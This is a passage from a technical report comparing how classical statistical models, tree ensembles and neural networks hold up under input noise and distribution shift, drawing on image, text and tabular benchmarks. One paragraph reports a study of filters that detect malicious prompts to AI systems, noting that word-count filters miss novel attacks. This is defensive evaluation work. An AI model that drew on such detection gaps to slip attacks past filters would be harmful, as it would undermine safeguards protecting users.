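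Better measurements in the training data can therefore make predictions worse. In this example, a model developed with exact readings and applied to single readings has a calibration slope of 0.8, so its predictions are too extreme. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* warns of this kind of miscalibration and recommends developing models with measurements like those in the intended setting. The same advice applies to a neural network, which would also learn the flatter relation from single readings and the steeper one from exact readings.

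### How trees respond

A decision tree's prediction changes only when noise pushes an input across a split. Suppose a tree splits applicants at an income of 30,000, and recorded incomes have errors with a standard deviation of 1,000. An applicant who earns 31,000 has a 16% chance of being recorded on the wrong side, while one who earns 35,000 has almost none. When an applicant does cross, the predicted risk may jump from 10% to 25%, however small the error was. If 2% of applicants fall into each 1,000-wide band of income near the split, about 1.6% of all applicants will cross it. With a logistic regression, the errors would change everyone's prediction slightly.

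In a tree ensemble, the large jump becomes a series of small steps because the trees split at different points, so the ensemble may respond to moderate noise much as a smooth model does. But when an error is large enough to push an input outside the training range, the ensemble's predictions level off, as described earlier, while linear scores and ReLU networks' outputs can keep growing.

Bishop's equivalence does not apply to trees, because the slope of a tree's predictions is zero everywhere except at the splits, where it is undefined. Training on noisy copies of each case can still help by blurring the positions of the splits.

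### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of noise in images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

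Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an early image network. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures how much accuracy the network loses under corruption instead of how accurate it is on corrupted images. Lower is better for both.

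| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 11.4% on average. The published ratio implies that ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 29%. ResNet-50 was more robust in that it scored higher on noisy images, but its accuracy dropped slightly more, by about 47 percentage points compared with AlexNet's 45. The later designs in the table improved on both measures.

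Making networks smaller did not help. A compact network called CondenseNet had an mCE of 80.8, and a more heavily pruned version had 84.6. Cleaning the images first did not help either. A standard denoising program raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also removed fine detail from images without noise.

### Augmentation and pretraining

Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, works best when the alterations resemble the noise at prediction time. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network with Gaussian noise, and its average accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%. But its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under changed contrast.

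The gain under noise shrank to less than four points on the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on uncompressed images and 10% accurate on compressed ones, although people can hardly tell them apart. The network had apparently adapted to one exact pattern of noise.

More varied augmentation works better. Adding training images repainted in the styles of artworks lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes methods that blend images or chain random alterations, and reports that adapting a network pretrained on a large collection can make it substantially more robust than training from scratch.

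Large pretrained networks now do well on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a network pretrained on unlabeled images, reports a corruption score of 19.6, where lower is better, against 24.1 for its predecessor and 22.7 for PEcore, a rival network. PEcore was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.3% against 88.4%). All these tests used a linear classifier that took its inputs from the pretrained network, so a linear classifier can handle noisy images well if its inputs are good enough.

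It is less clear whether such networks can handle unfamiliar noise or only noise like that in their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in the LAION collection of web images. They built a new test with six artificial distortions, such as mosaics of smaller pictures, and ran 58 models on it. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more between models. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so familiarity with the corruptions can't fully explain the models' robustness.

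Pretrained networks can also lose accuracy when inputs are noisy. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, was 25.7% accurate on ImageNet-C overall but 13.0% accurate under Gaussian noise. Of the 19 corruptions tested in *SwordBench* (2026), only Gaussian noise and shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light, consistently lowered accuracy across several pretrained networks.

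The newest models that answer questions about images lose little accuracy when the images are noisy. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, added Gaussian noise to computer-generated scenes and tested ten such models on geometry and physics questions. At the highest noise level, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.1% to 64.0%. Claude Opus 5 fell from 62.4% to 56.2%, the largest drop of the ten, but still had the second-highest score. Some of the weaker models could not fall far, because their scores on clean images were not much higher than what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The scenes are also simpler than photographs.

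*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that severe noise in photographs lowered one model's accuracy from 61.9% to 57.4%. A version trained to reconstruct corrupted image features was more accurate both without the noise (63.5%) and with it (60.4%). Repairing the features without adapting the rest of the model is less reliable. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), such repairs raised accuracy slightly under the mildest Gaussian noise but lowered it slightly at the two higher levels.

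### Missing comparisons with classical models

None of these ImageNet-C results includes a classical model that works directly on pixels. Such a model would classify ImageNet so poorly even without noise that its loss of accuracy would mean little. Pruned networks are no substitute, since they still have far more parameters than a typical regression. The digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues compares the two families, but only on adversarial examples. Miller and colleagues tested both families on CIFAR-10, but the linear trend that makes their results easy to compare does not hold under Gaussian noise.

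Research on measurement error has the opposite gap. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* describes earlier studies of models used in clinics that measure inputs differently from the researchers who built the models, but its real-data examples use logistic regression rather than neural networks. The theory predicts that input noise will harm a steep model more than a flat one. It doesn't predict whether a neural network or a classical model will be steeper on a given table, because that depends on the penalty, the training noise and the data.

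A direct test would fit a ridge-penalised logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network to the same table, then add errors of realistic size to the test inputs. Each model would need to be trained once on clean inputs and once on inputs as noisy as the test inputs. Otherwise, a model could score best just because it happened to have a stronger penalty.

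## Evidence from images and text

The largest direct comparison of neural networks with simpler models under distribution shift uses images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, the 2021 paper cited earlier to help explain effective robustness, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested them about 100,000 times, often at several stages of training. The comparison for text is smaller but shows more clearly what pretraining adds.

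### One line for both families

The non-neural models worked directly on pixels. They included logistic and ridge regression, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour methods (which copy the labels of the most similar training images) and two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and AdaBoost. The regressions are classical statistical models in form, but they had many parameters. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so logistic regression with ten classes has about 30,000 weights.

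On CIFAR-10.2, the newly collected version of CIFAR-10, all these models fell on the same line as the networks. The table gives R², the share of variance in the rescaled scores that a line explained, for this and other shifts. The satellite, animal and tissue images come from the *WILDS* benchmark.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected in the same way | 0.997 |
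| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from another source | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, pretrained networks | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
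| Tissue images from three hospitals | Tissue images from another hospital | 0.40 |

The looser fits for animal photographs may partly reflect measurement error, since many species have ten or fewer test images.

Miller and colleagues tried to move models off the line. They took ridge regression, a random-feature model and a ResNet, which had low, moderate and high accuracy on CIFAR-10. They varied the ridge penalty from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰ and the ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, tested the ResNet after each of 350 passes through the data, and trained on as few as 1,000 of the 50,000 images. These changes moved the models along the line but not off it.

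At equal in-distribution accuracy, neither family is more robust to these shifts. But networks reach accuracies that regressions on raw pixels cannot, and they remain more accurate under shift. Whether they also lose fewer points depends on their in-distribution accuracy. For example, three models on the line used earlier (slope 0.9, intercept −0.3) all have zero effective robustness but lose different amounts. A regression falls 10 points, from 40% to 30%; a mediocre network falls 13 points, from 70% to 57%; and a good network falls 7 points, from 95% to 88%.

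This is some evidence against Hand's view that a complex model's lead tends to disappear when the data change. But Hand was mostly concerned with changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, which these image sets hardly test. Friedman suggested heavier regularisation when the data change, but it brought no benefit beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicted.

The common line is also less certain for harder image sets. In their ImageNet experiments, Miller and colleagues tested a linear model, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. These models were close to the networks' line on ImageNetV2 and drawings, but the line predicted their accuracy less well on ImageNet-A and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings.

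### Why a line appears and when it breaks

The Gaussian theory mentioned earlier can be written as one equation. Suppose the inputs of two classes are centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift moves the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, moves the other centre to the opposite point, and multiplies σ by γ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

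probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + [β/(γσ)] × cos(θ, Δ)

The first term gives the line, and the second gives the deviation from it, which depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. With d inputs, the cosine of that angle is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 image but 0.32 for a credit table with ten columns. If β/(γσ) is 0.5, image classifiers stay very close to the line, but a credit model with an expected accuracy of 80% could easily end up at 75% or 84%. The theory therefore gives much less reason to expect a tight line for small tables than for images.

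The equation also suggests three ways the linear relationship can fail. An adversary who knows the models can choose Δ to make particular ones perform worse. Pretraining data may contain information about Δ, which lets a model perform better than the line predicts. The shift may also change the spread of the inputs by different factors in different directions, which probably explains the poor fit under Gaussian noise.

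Suppose one classifier uses an input whose class centres are 0.2 from the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another uses an input whose class centres are 2 from the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1. Both are 97.7% accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both inputs reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 65% and the second's to 96%. If the noise's standard deviation were instead half that of each input, both would fall to 96%. In this setting, Miller and colleagues found that a ridge penalty improves robustness, since it discourages the large weights that a classifier needs to exploit inputs with little spread.

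The results on tissue images are harder to explain. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from chance to 95% at a new one. Random seeds did not explain most of this variation, because averaging each model over ten runs left R² at 0.39. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help either. Randomly altering the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over runs. It also raised average accuracy at the new hospital.

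Another possible reason is that the test set may be less varied than its size suggests, because its 85,054 image patches come from only ten slides. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 images, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images by altering a few originals many times, and this alone made the line fit much worse. The tissue experiment included networks and random-feature models but no logistic regression, so it doesn't show which family is more robust to a change of hospital.

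### Trends that bend or reverse

When accuracy after a shift rises with in-distribution accuracy, the model that is best in-distribution is also best after the shift, which makes model selection easy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relationship can also be reversed. They took ten networks trained on the tissue images, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 linear classifiers on the networks' features. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

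The pattern became clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers at once with a penalty for relying on the same features. As in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Earlier studies may have missed such trends because they pooled different networks at a single stage of training.

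Teney and colleagues found inverse trends to some extent on four of five other datasets. These trends can have the same cause as in the earlier regression example with an unstable input z. If the effect of z reverses, the models that rely most on z have the highest accuracy before the shift and the lowest after it.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noise in the training data can also reverse the trend when the inputs include many nuisance features, which don't help predict the class. A model can use these features to fit the noise, which does little harm until a shift changes them. They proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

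A more basic criticism is that popular benchmarks show a line because they leave out the most harmful shifts, so the line reflects the choice of test data as much as the models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that in many of these benchmarks, shortcuts do not change in ways that would hurt a model that uses them. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* supports this theoretically, showing that a strong line should not appear when non-causal correlations reverse after the shift.

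Averages can also hide reversals. If a better model gains 10 points on 60% of the shifted images and loses 5 on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 4 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the search involved thousands of models and excluded images that were simply hard to classify. A search this large will find some reversals by chance, so it matters that the images in each group had something recognisable in common.

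The common line thus describes many mild shifts in images well, but it may not hold for other shifts. A hospital that expects different equipment or patients would need test data from elsewhere before trusting the model with the best in-distribution score.

### How CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was among the first networks to perform far better on natural image shifts than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. The CLIP networks lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet networks.

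Pretraining does not always have this effect. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images. The networks became more accurate both before and after the shift, but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the animal photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than fixed cameras do.

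Miller and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear regression to the features that CLIP computes from each image. On CIFAR-10, this regression was above the line that regressions on pixels follow. On satellite images it was not, possibly because CLIP was trained on data from the web, which contains few such images. How much a classical model gains from pretrained features may therefore depend on how relevant the pretraining data are.

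CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

- **The number of images.** Earlier experiments had already shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
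- **Captions during training.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images. A CLIP network trained on these captions was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same images with ordinary labels.
- **Phrases at test time.** Changing the phrases sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by making the network less accurate. Mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect.
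- **The training objective.** CLIP learns by contrasting matching pairs with mismatched ones. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar objectives gained little or no robustness.
- **The source of the images.** Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on about 15 million YFCC photographs without captions, then trained it further on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets. A CLIP network trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so both had similar effective robustness, above that of ImageNet networks.

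Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments show convincingly that the images matter more than the captions, but are weaker evidence about diversity because they compare whole collections that differ in many ways. The YFCC networks were also far less accurate than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's training images were not available for the same test. In 2023, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The comparison by Shi and colleagues showed that the size of the advantage also depends on how robustness is measured.

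### Whether CLIP had seen the test

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) attributes CLIP's advantage on natural shifts to overlap between its training images and the test images. One reason it gives is that the advantage did not carry over to the other shifts it tested. It also criticises OpenAI's own check for overlap. Its evidence that overlap helped comes from a small part of CLIP's training data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

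*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested CLIP networks trained on different parts of LAION, a collection of web images. A network trained on natural photographs had much lower effective robustness on paintings and sketches than one whose training data included many of them. Its effective robustness was much closer to that of the ImageNet networks. The choice of training images made almost no difference on shifts between kinds of photograph. CLIP's success with sketches therefore seems to come largely from training on many sketches, but this doesn't explain its robustness to changes in ordinary photographs.

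Later tests showed that the gains are uneven. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), CLIP networks had higher effective robustness than other ImageNet models for six of ten visual factors. The factors on which they did better depended on the training data. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), networks trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on the WIT dataset, but less robust to unusual backgrounds and poses.

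Newer models that take both images and text can still lose accuracy on ordinary images when they are trained to handle misleading ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two such models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on images in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. As these examples became more varied, the models did better on new kinds of misleading image but worse on ordinary ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cited *WILDS* as showing that even methods that excel on artificial shifts have large gaps under natural ones.

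### Bag-of-words models, LSTMs and transformers

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of text model. Bag-of-words models, the closest of the three to a classical model, use the words in a text but ignore their order. LSTMs are neural networks that read a text word by word while updating a memory. The pretrained transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, had already learned from large amounts of text.

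The table gives the percentage accuracy in judging whether a film review is positive. One dataset contains short reviews by experts, and the other full-length reviews by the public. The LSTMs represent words as lists of numbers (word2vec or GloVe) that other researchers had learned from large text collections.

| Model | Trained on short, tested on short | Trained on short, tested on long | Trained on long, tested on long | Trained on long, tested on short |
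|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The pretrained transformers were more robust in both senses, since they scored higher after the shift and their scores dropped less. The LSTMs were not consistently more robust than the bag-of-words model. After training on long reviews, the LSTM with word2vec was 4 points more accurate than the bag-of-words model on long reviews but almost 15 points less accurate on short ones. A neural network without broad pretraining can therefore be much less robust than a very simple model.

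On the long reviews, BERT Base and the LSTM with GloVe had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy (91.8% and 91.3%), but BERT was 7.7 points more accurate after the shift. The amount of pretraining text alone can't explain the difference, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, BERT learned from about 3 billion words or word pieces and GloVe from about 840 billion. BERT learned to represent words in context, while GloVe represents each word the same way wherever it occurs.

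Differences were larger when models had to judge how similar two sentences are. When models trained on photo captions were tested on video descriptions, the correlation between RoBERTa's predictions and human ratings stayed at 0.94. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.38 for the LSTM with word2vec and from 0.40 to 0.04 for the bag-of-words model. Moving from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Japanese ones had less effect, as the bag-of-words model lost 3 points and the LSTM with word2vec gained 1.6.

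Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether models were less confident about text unlike any in their training data. They set each model's confidence threshold to flag 95% of texts from unrelated sources, such as news and online discussions. At that threshold, the bag-of-words model wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary film reviews on average, compared with 30% for BERT Large and 95% for flagging at random.

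*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022), a follow-up with the same models, reports that the advantage of pretrained transformers is not universal. Larger models were not always more robust either, since BERT Large lost slightly more accuracy than BERT Base when the reviews changed from short to long.

### What large language models changed

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested filters that detect malicious prompts to AI systems. The test set contained 3,196 attacks of kinds missing from the filters' training data and 100 harmless prompts. The reported scores imply that support vector machines based on word counts caught less than 30% of the attacks, and a random forest about 6%. One pretrained transformer caught roughly half, and another roughly two-thirds. Mamba-130M, a small pretrained network that is not a transformer, caught 97.5%.

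Filters based on word counts labelled 72% of the attacks harmless with high confidence, because new attacks use words that the filters never learned to associate with danger. Mamba's F1 score (0.981) was slightly lower than a filter would get by flagging everything (0.985), and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

Large language models often need no further training for a task, because they can learn it from a few examples in the prompt. Distribution shift is then a difference between those examples and the new cases. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples from one set of film reviews, with arbitrary words in place of "positive" and "negative", and tested them on reviews from another set. Unlike with BERT, size helped a great deal. The smallest model was 44% accurate, compared with 80% when the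 examples came from the same set as the test, while the largest was 92% accurate, compared with 93%.

It is also unclear which text counts as out-of-distribution after broad pretraining. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, includes sentences with misspellings, extra spaces or Shakespearean vocabulary. A model trained on much of the web has probably been trained on a lot of Shakespeare and many spelling mistakes, so these sentences may be a much smaller shift for it than for a bag-of-words classifier trained on modern reviews.

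## Evidence from tabular data

Classical statistical models are most likely to compete with neural networks on tabular data, because columns such as income or blood pressure are already in a form that a regression can use. However, the largest benchmark of distribution shift in tabular data compares only neural networks and tree ensembles, and there is less evidence on linear models.

### TableShift

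*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods, none of them a linear or logistic regression, on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In each task, the shifted test set contains a group that is missing from the training data, such as people in another region or students at ten new schools. The study gave every method 100 tuning trials and chose its settings using only in-distribution data.

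The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on ten of the tasks, calculated from the published results. It leaves out three tasks on which most models predicted the same outcome for everyone, and two intensive-care tasks that were too large for some of the networks. The shift gaps are calculated from unrounded averages.

| Model | Type | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
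| CatBoost | tree ensemble | 84.6 | 76.7 | 7.9 |
| LightGBM | tree ensemble | 84.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |
| XGBoost | tree ensemble | 84.1 | 75.3 | 8.8 |
| FT-Transformer | network | 84.1 | 76.2 | 7.9 |
| NODE | network | 84.3 | 75.9 | 8.5 |
| SAINT | network | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.5 |
| ResNet | network | 84.0 | 75.6 | 8.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | network | 84.1 | 75.2 | 9.0 |
| TabTransformer | network | 82.6 | 72.5 | 10.1 |

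Neither family is more robust here in either sense. After the shift, all the models except TabTransformer score within 1.5 points of one another, and changing the random seed can make as large a difference on a single task. On shifted data about high blood pressure, for example, the multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) scored between 58.3% and 59.8% in three runs.

Tree ensembles were clearly better than neural networks on one intensive-care task, predicting whether a patient would have a long stay. They were right for 66% to 67% of patients whose type of insurance differed from those in the training data, while the networks were right for 54% to 61%. Predicting the more common outcome for every patient would have been right 54% of the time. This task has more than 1,000 inputs and only about 8,600 training cases, so the networks had probably learned little even before the shift.

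The choice of tasks may have put tree ensembles at a disadvantage. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which tuned tree ensembles lost a significant amount of accuracy. Where several ways of splitting the data seemed plausible, they chose those that reduced the tree ensembles' accuracy most. The average gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost under a typical shift.

They also report a linear trend between accuracy before and after the shift, with a correlation of 0.81 across all models and tasks. Unlike the trend for images, which relates many models on the same task, this one combines tasks of different difficulty. Predicting unemployment is easy in both populations (about 97% and 96% accuracy for XGBoost), and predicting hospital readmission is hard in both (65% and 61%). These differences between tasks would produce a correlation even if the best model on each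 task before the shift were a poor choice after it.

### Why accuracy falls when outcomes become more common

The shift gap was larger in tasks where the frequency of the outcome had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues report that in-distribution accuracy and the change in outcome frequency together explain 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because the same regression on XGBoost's 15 published results explains about 77%. If the regression has no intercept, software often measures variance around zero instead of around the mean, which would raise the 77% to 99%.

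Part of the link between label shift and the gap is simple arithmetic. Let π be the frequency of the outcome, s₁ the share of cases with the outcome that a model classifies correctly, and s₀ the same share for cases without it. Then

accuracy = π × s₁ + (1 − π) × s₀

Pure label shift changes π but not s₁ or s₀. Suppose a model correctly classifies 40% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. If the disease's prevalence rises from 20% to 40%, the model's accuracy falls from 84% to 73%, although it ranks patients as well as before.

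In all 15 tasks, the outcome that was rarer in the original population is more common in the shifted one. The selection of tasks probably explains this, since a change in the other direction would usually have raised accuracy.

The clearest example is predicting which children have too much lead in their blood. Every model was 97.1% accurate in-distribution and 92.0% accurate on children from poorer households. A model that predicts normal levels for every child gets the same scores, because 2.9% of the first group and 8.0% of the second have high levels. The 5.1-point gap therefore measures the difference in how common high levels are, not the models' robustness. The sepsis task has the same problem, as does predicting repayment of home-equity loans, where 8 of the 12 methods tested gave every applicant the same prediction.

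TableShift also provides little evidence about concept shift. Its measure of concept shift compares a network's internal activations on inputs from the two populations. The measure doesn't use outcomes from the shifted population, so it can't detect a change in P(Y|X). It correlates almost perfectly (0.99) with the benchmark's measure of covariate shift, probably because both mainly reflect changes in the inputs.

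### The cost of robust training

Gardner and colleagues conclude that robust training methods can shrink the shift gap, but only by lowering in-distribution accuracy. The loss of accuracy is better supported than the smaller gap. Their averages for ordinary models include a task about students' answers, on which every model lost more than 30 points. The averages for most of the robust methods omit this task because those methods were impractical with its roughly 700 training schools. The table compares methods on the nine tasks they share.

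| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary multilayer perceptron | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| Robust optimisation, no groups | 83.3 | 79.4 | 3.9 |
| Robust optimisation over known groups | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |

CORAL trains a network to produce similar internal features for every training group. On the same tasks, CORAL and invariant risk minimisation made a multilayer perceptron less accurate both before and after the shift, without reducing the gap. The two kinds of robust optimisation made almost no difference. Group-based robust optimisation also did not consistently improve stronger networks, such as FT-Transformer.

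### WhyShift

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the WhyShift testbed in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their main question was whether P(Y|X) changes. They trained 22 methods, including logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks, with 200 settings for each method and pair of populations. They used the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to split XGBoost's loss of accuracy into the parts due to changes in the inputs and in P(Y|X).

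In 87% of the population pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the change in P(Y|X) caused over half of the fall. An August 2025 version of the testbed covers 8 datasets, 172 population pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. In this version, changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

The table shows eight pairs from the first version. The last column gives R² for a straight line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it, across all methods and settings.

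| Prediction | Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| High income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
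| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| High income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits best in the last two rows, where changes in the inputs caused most of the loss. Liu and colleagues created the last shift by changing the mix of ages within California. In the other six rows, in-distribution accuracy is a much weaker guide to the best model. But the share of the loss due to P(Y|X) doesn't determine the fit on its own, because road accidents has the worst fit but one of the smaller shares of those six.

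The ranking of logistic regression, tree ensembles and networks changed from one shift to the next, so none was the most robust throughout. Tree ensembles scored well on the new population in six of the seven main settings, which exclude South Dakota. But they lost about as much accuracy as other methods, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they did well mainly because they fitted the original population better. Robust optimisation was competitive in three settings and weak in the others. Both robust optimisation and tree ensembles improved markedly when they were tuned on data from the new population.

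### Income in Puerto Rico

The shift from California to Puerto Rico shows why the type of model may matter less than the available data. XGBoost's accuracy in predicting whether people earned at least $50,000 fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. About 89% of people in the Puerto Rican data earned less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than using the model.

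Income may depend on English proficiency differently in the two places, and the original inputs did not include it. When Liu and colleagues added it, XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and all 22 methods improved substantially. The same input made no clear difference in South Dakota, so it helped with one particular shift but did not make the models more robust in general.

Even 79.7% is below the accuracy of the constant prediction, which suggests that the models mainly needed a correction for the lower frequency of high incomes. About 41% of the Californians had a high income, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. If this were pure label shift, everyone's odds of a high income would be about 0.17 times as high in Puerto Rico as in California, and a profile with a 70% chance of a high income in California would have a 28% chance in Puerto Rico. A model that still used the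 Californian probabilities and a 50% threshold would predict a high income for people with this profile and be wrong about many of them.

Label shift also changes P(Y|X), so the decomposition counts it as such a change. The finding that P(Y|X) usually changes is therefore consistent with TableShift's emphasis on label shift. But the finding doesn't show how often models get worse at ranking cases, which a new intercept could not fix. Showing that would require measuring AUC.

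A little new data can help all the model families. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled Puerto Rican cases to 20,000 Californian ones and refitted logistic regression, a network and three kinds of tree ensemble. The new cases helped more when they came from the group where the relation seemed to have changed most, roughly college-educated people in management, business and education.

### Performance in demographic groups

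A model can also fail on a group that was present in training but too small to influence the fit much. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, tested 17 kinds of model in more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups, usually by race and sex, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. The baselines included logistic regression and an ordinary multilayer perceptron.

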